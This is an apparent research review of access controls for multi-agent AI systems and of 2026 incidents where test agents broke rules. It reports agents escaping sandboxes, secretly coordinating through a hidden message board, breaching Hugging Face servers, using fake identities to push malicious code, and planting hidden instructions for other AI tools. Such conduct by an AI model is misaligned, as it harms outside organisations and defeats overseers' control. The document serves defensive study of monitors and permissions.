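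Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, staged the same thing with agents in a home. A search agent from an outside supplier had hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked. It couldn't access the lock, so it asked the other agents for help, and the smart-lock agent opened the door.

A task's limits can also get lost when one agent passes it to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. Jing quotes an industry analysis's claim that agents, unlike people, can approve their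 own requests "by routing through each other."

Delegated authority may outlast the agent that delegated it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of helpers that keep running after someone shuts down their supervisor. Withdrawing a permission therefore has to interrupt work already under way.

### Tying permission to the original task

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that permissions never grow along the chain of agents. Each agent gets only the permissions that its own role allows and that the agent before it also had. In the invoice example, the finance agent would inherit read-only permissions and could not pay anyone, although its role normally includes payments. The system also forbids certain combinations of actions within one session, such as reading confidential documents and then emailing an outsider, and compares each action with the task the user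 declared.

To test this, Muruaga assumed that the attacker had already compromised the agent and inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's run. The success rate for data theft fell to zero, from 75% to 100% depending on the kind of work. For manipulation, such as creating a false calendar entry, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still worked used the same kind of action as the real task, so the system could not distinguish them from legitimate work.

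The results were weaker on another benchmark, where 60% of attacks that needed only one harmful action within the agent's permissions still succeeded. The method also requires someone to list the dangerous combinations beforehand. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate for data theft on that benchmark rose from zero to 40%.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also checks where sensitive details come from. It issues a short-lived permission for one action, resource, purpose and session. An agent can pass this permission on but can't broaden it. A payment can go ahead only if the recipient appears in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions, and not just in a document the agent has read. With AgentCap in place, no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded on either of two benchmarks.

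Ji and colleagues' system tracks information as it passes from agent to agent and blocks any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool. It reduced the attack success rate to zero on two benchmarks. They had no large benchmark for attacks that one agent relays through another, so they tested this kind of attack in a single staged case, in which the system kept a front door locked.

Both systems could stop the attack on the web shop, but they might also stop the legitimate job. The company asked for foreign-currency payments without naming a library, so the name always comes from the web. A system that treats library names as sensitive will reject every library the researcher finds. The two false alarms in Ji and colleagues' tests arose in a similar way, after an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The company would need to have a person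 approve the library or check it against an approved list.

### Secret cooperation

These tests provide little evidence about agents that work together against the company. Jing leaves collusion out, and Muruaga's basic assumption is that the attacker controls one member of the chain. The studies of covert coordination reviewed in *SoK* show that models can do this, but they don't show that deployed agents often do.

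Collusion is also hard to distinguish from shared error. Two agents that approve the same bad change may have cooperated, or they may have made the same mistake because they run on the same model or read the same false report. Clark and Wilson proposed countering collusion among people by choosing at random who works with whom. Random pairing helps much less when the agents are copies of one model, because they are likely to share the same weaknesses. It would have to draw on different models and, preferably, different sources of evidence.

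### Delay, computing and blocked work

Checking permissions takes very little time. Muruaga's check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, and Ji and colleagues' policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. A review by another model takes much longer, because that model has to read the change and write a judgement.

Ji and colleagues' full system includes a memory component, which increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by about a third on short tasks and lengthened the time from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. On longer tasks with several agents, the system used fewer tokens than the unprotected team. But the researchers had switched off the security policies for those runs, so they did not measure how often the policies would block honest teamwork.

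Blocked work is the larger drawback. In Muruaga's tests, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve doubtful actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. Jing's system refused 11.1% of harmless cases. If a job needed ten operations and each independently had that chance of refusal, about 69% of honest jobs would have at least one operation refused. In practice, the system would probably refuse the same kinds of operation repeatedly, so the company could at least see which rule to fix.

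Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8. The score loses 30% of its value after a refusal and closes 1% of its remaining gap to 1 after each normal action. Their sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal lowers the starting score to 0.56, so an honest agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again.

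Stopping a job halfway can also leave the user worse off. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a personal assistant agent trying to rent a flat when the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history. A security monitor ends the exchange without asking the user. The data stays private, but the user may lose a deposit. If the monitor had paused the exchange instead, the user could have refused the demand and tried to save the booking.

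## Incidents with deployed AI agents: what was noticed, by whom and how late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By early August, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also disclosed that agents in their tests had acted against real organisations. The questions researchers asked about human insiders also apply to these incidents: what access the agents had, what signs came first, who noticed and how late, and what ended the activity.

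No outsider is known to have hijacked any of these agents, so they were not compromised in the way the web shop's researcher was. They also don't fit the usual picture of a malicious agent, because they broke the rules while trying to finish tasks their owners had set.

### Three warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products to see its models' full capabilities. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they shared a login to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

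On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The shared login already let them write there, so they needed no hacking.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

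The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. Responders investigating the crash found an administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. But the leaders of the incident response still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, hidden in folder names.

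Rebuilding the store removed the notes but did not stop agents from starting a second board. Those agents ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked passwords and flaws in its systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

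OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. The tests ended because of an alert on 19 July about other agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company and contacted Hugging Face. By then, 69 days had passed since the first note and nine since the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

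OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Its staff and tools detected the agents three times before the intrusion. The failure was in deciding what to do next, and the people who made that decision each knew only part of what had happened.

The 19 July alert also shows that material an agent leaves behind can stay dangerous for a long time. In a separate run that day, agents using a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access.

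### Hard tasks as a warning sign

The clearest early sign was in the tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The files on human saboteurs contain no such comparison with cases in which nothing went wrong. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task. A company can use both facts before an agent does anything improper, by removing impossible tasks or limiting how long an agent may keep trying. They are much weaker grounds for suspecting a particular agent, since an honest agent can also work on an impossible task for hours and fail.

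In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found no evidence that any of the other agents tried to report or stop the attack. One agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents that knew most about the attack were therefore the least likely to object to it, and nobody yet knows how much they influenced one another.

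### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible for the intrusion. The company had found it through anomaly detection, using a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face took at most about five days to catch them. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

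Anomaly detection succeeded here, but Hugging Face had an easier problem than OpenAI. The agents were outsiders on Hugging Face's systems, and they left more than 17,000 recorded events. Inside OpenAI, the agents had been assigned to hack, so an attack in the logs probably looked much like a test in progress.

Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own machines. A company investigating one of its own agents could face the same refusal and have to look for another model when it most needs to act quickly.

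For several days, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI, which had the attacker's logs, did not know about the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

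This is the best documented of the cases because both companies kept records. The credentials OpenAI found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation.

### Three days at the AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

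In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The detection was partly luck, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise while it ran. An agent that behaved just as badly without using Tor might have continued for longer.

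People outside AISI limited the harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The invented supporters were meant to fake agreement among several independent people. This failed because the real approver read the change and had nothing to gain from accepting it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

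As at OpenAI, impossible tasks contributed to the rule-breaking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

The same agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might read them. If one of those tools had followed the instructions, it would have become a compromised agent, acting inside another company on behalf of an attacking AI agent.

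### Anthropic's search through old tests

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing transcripts of past tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

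In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The web shop's attacker used a similar package. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and partly to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

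Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is a later collection of milder cases, some from the company's everyday internal use of Claude. Models submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude also sent police a false murder tip during tests. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the July incidents and says they had minimal effect on the real world.

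### How far the cases can be compared

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| What exposed the agents | Alert about OpenAI's own systems | Alert about data leaving through Tor | Review of old transcripts |
| Time until discovery | Nine days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face | Up to three days | Found only in a later review |
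| What ended the activity or limited the harm | Hugging Face's defences, then a shutdown of the tests | Shutdown within an hour, and a maintainer's refusal | Paused tests afterwards |

People outside the security staff detected most of the human sabotage incidents, usually after something broke. Security tools played a larger part in detecting these AI incidents, though a crash exposed the break-in at OpenAI's package store and a volunteer stopped the worst of the AISI agents' plans.

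Three cases are very few, and the organisations that ran the agents wrote most of the accounts. OpenAI had outside help from the security company CrowdStrike, and it asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent assessment. Even so, a company can only disclose what it has found. All three cases involved attacks on outsiders, who may notice and complain. If an agent quietly spoiled its own team's work, there would be no outside victim to report it.

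The cases also come from security tests in which the agents' job was to attack something and some safeguards were off. The AISI and Anthropic incidents mostly involve agents working alone, so only the OpenAI case provides much evidence about how a large group behaves.

These incidents can't be used to estimate a base rate. At AISI, 8% of runs contained an unsanctioned action. Anthropic found three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test records, or about 1 in 47,000 if each incident came from one record. The two rates differ nearly 4,000-fold, and neither applies to an agent updating a web shop.

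### Treating an agent as an insider

AISI concludes that capable agents with privileged access inside an organisation can cause harm when they exceed their authority. This description is close to the usual definition of an insider, and it supports the view that companies should manage agents as insider risks.

Careless permissions were only part of the problem in these cases. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, Anthropic's partner left internet access open, and OpenAI gave many agents the same login. But OpenAI's agents also obtained administrator rights that nobody there had given them, then passed stolen credentials to one another. A list of the permissions OpenAI had granted would therefore have badly understated what its agents could do.

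Companies also have good reasons to grant more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now grants such access routinely because its developers get more done. The company divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, and believes better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance. More access increases the possible damage, however well the agent usually behaves.

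### Watching agents at work

The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had much tighter limits than OpenAI's. According to Martin, each agent had its own virtual machine, which could connect to the outside only through a gateway to the model, the shared code and the team's database. Agents could still have misused the database, as OpenAI's agents misused the package store, but Anthropic knew where they were supposed to communicate and could read what they wrote. Only one of the team's two monitors, a classifier that checked commands before they ran, could block misconduct, because the other worked offline.

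At first, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user for permission before each action. In ordinary use, people approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that this kind of supervision was fallible. The approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests, because a careful user would have approved even more of them if nearly all were harmless. To measure carelessness, Anthropic would need to know how often users approved harmful requests.

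A newer mode lets a classifier decide instead. According to Forkast, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted. If 1 command in 1,000 were overeager, the classifier would block about 83 overeager commands and 400 harmless ones in every 100,000, so roughly one block in six would be correct. If the errors were independent, an agent that ran 200 harmless commands would have a 55% chance of having at least one blocked.

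Wrongly blocking an agent usually does little harm, far less than investigating an honest employee, because the agent can try another approach. But an agent that keeps looking for another way after a refusal also behaves as OpenAI's agents did, so a monitor has to distinguish sensible persistence from an attempt to get round the rules. The 83% figure concerns overeager agents, and a deliberate attacker would probably be harder to catch.

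OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident closely, and staff had received a good alert two weeks before the breach and did not stop the run.

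The new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the new monitor. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, somebody would have needed a reason to let the 27 June run continue, which it did because nobody saw a need to stop it. But every false alarm that takes more than half an hour to resolve will interrupt honest work, and if that happens every day, staff will be tempted to clear alerts without investigating them properly.
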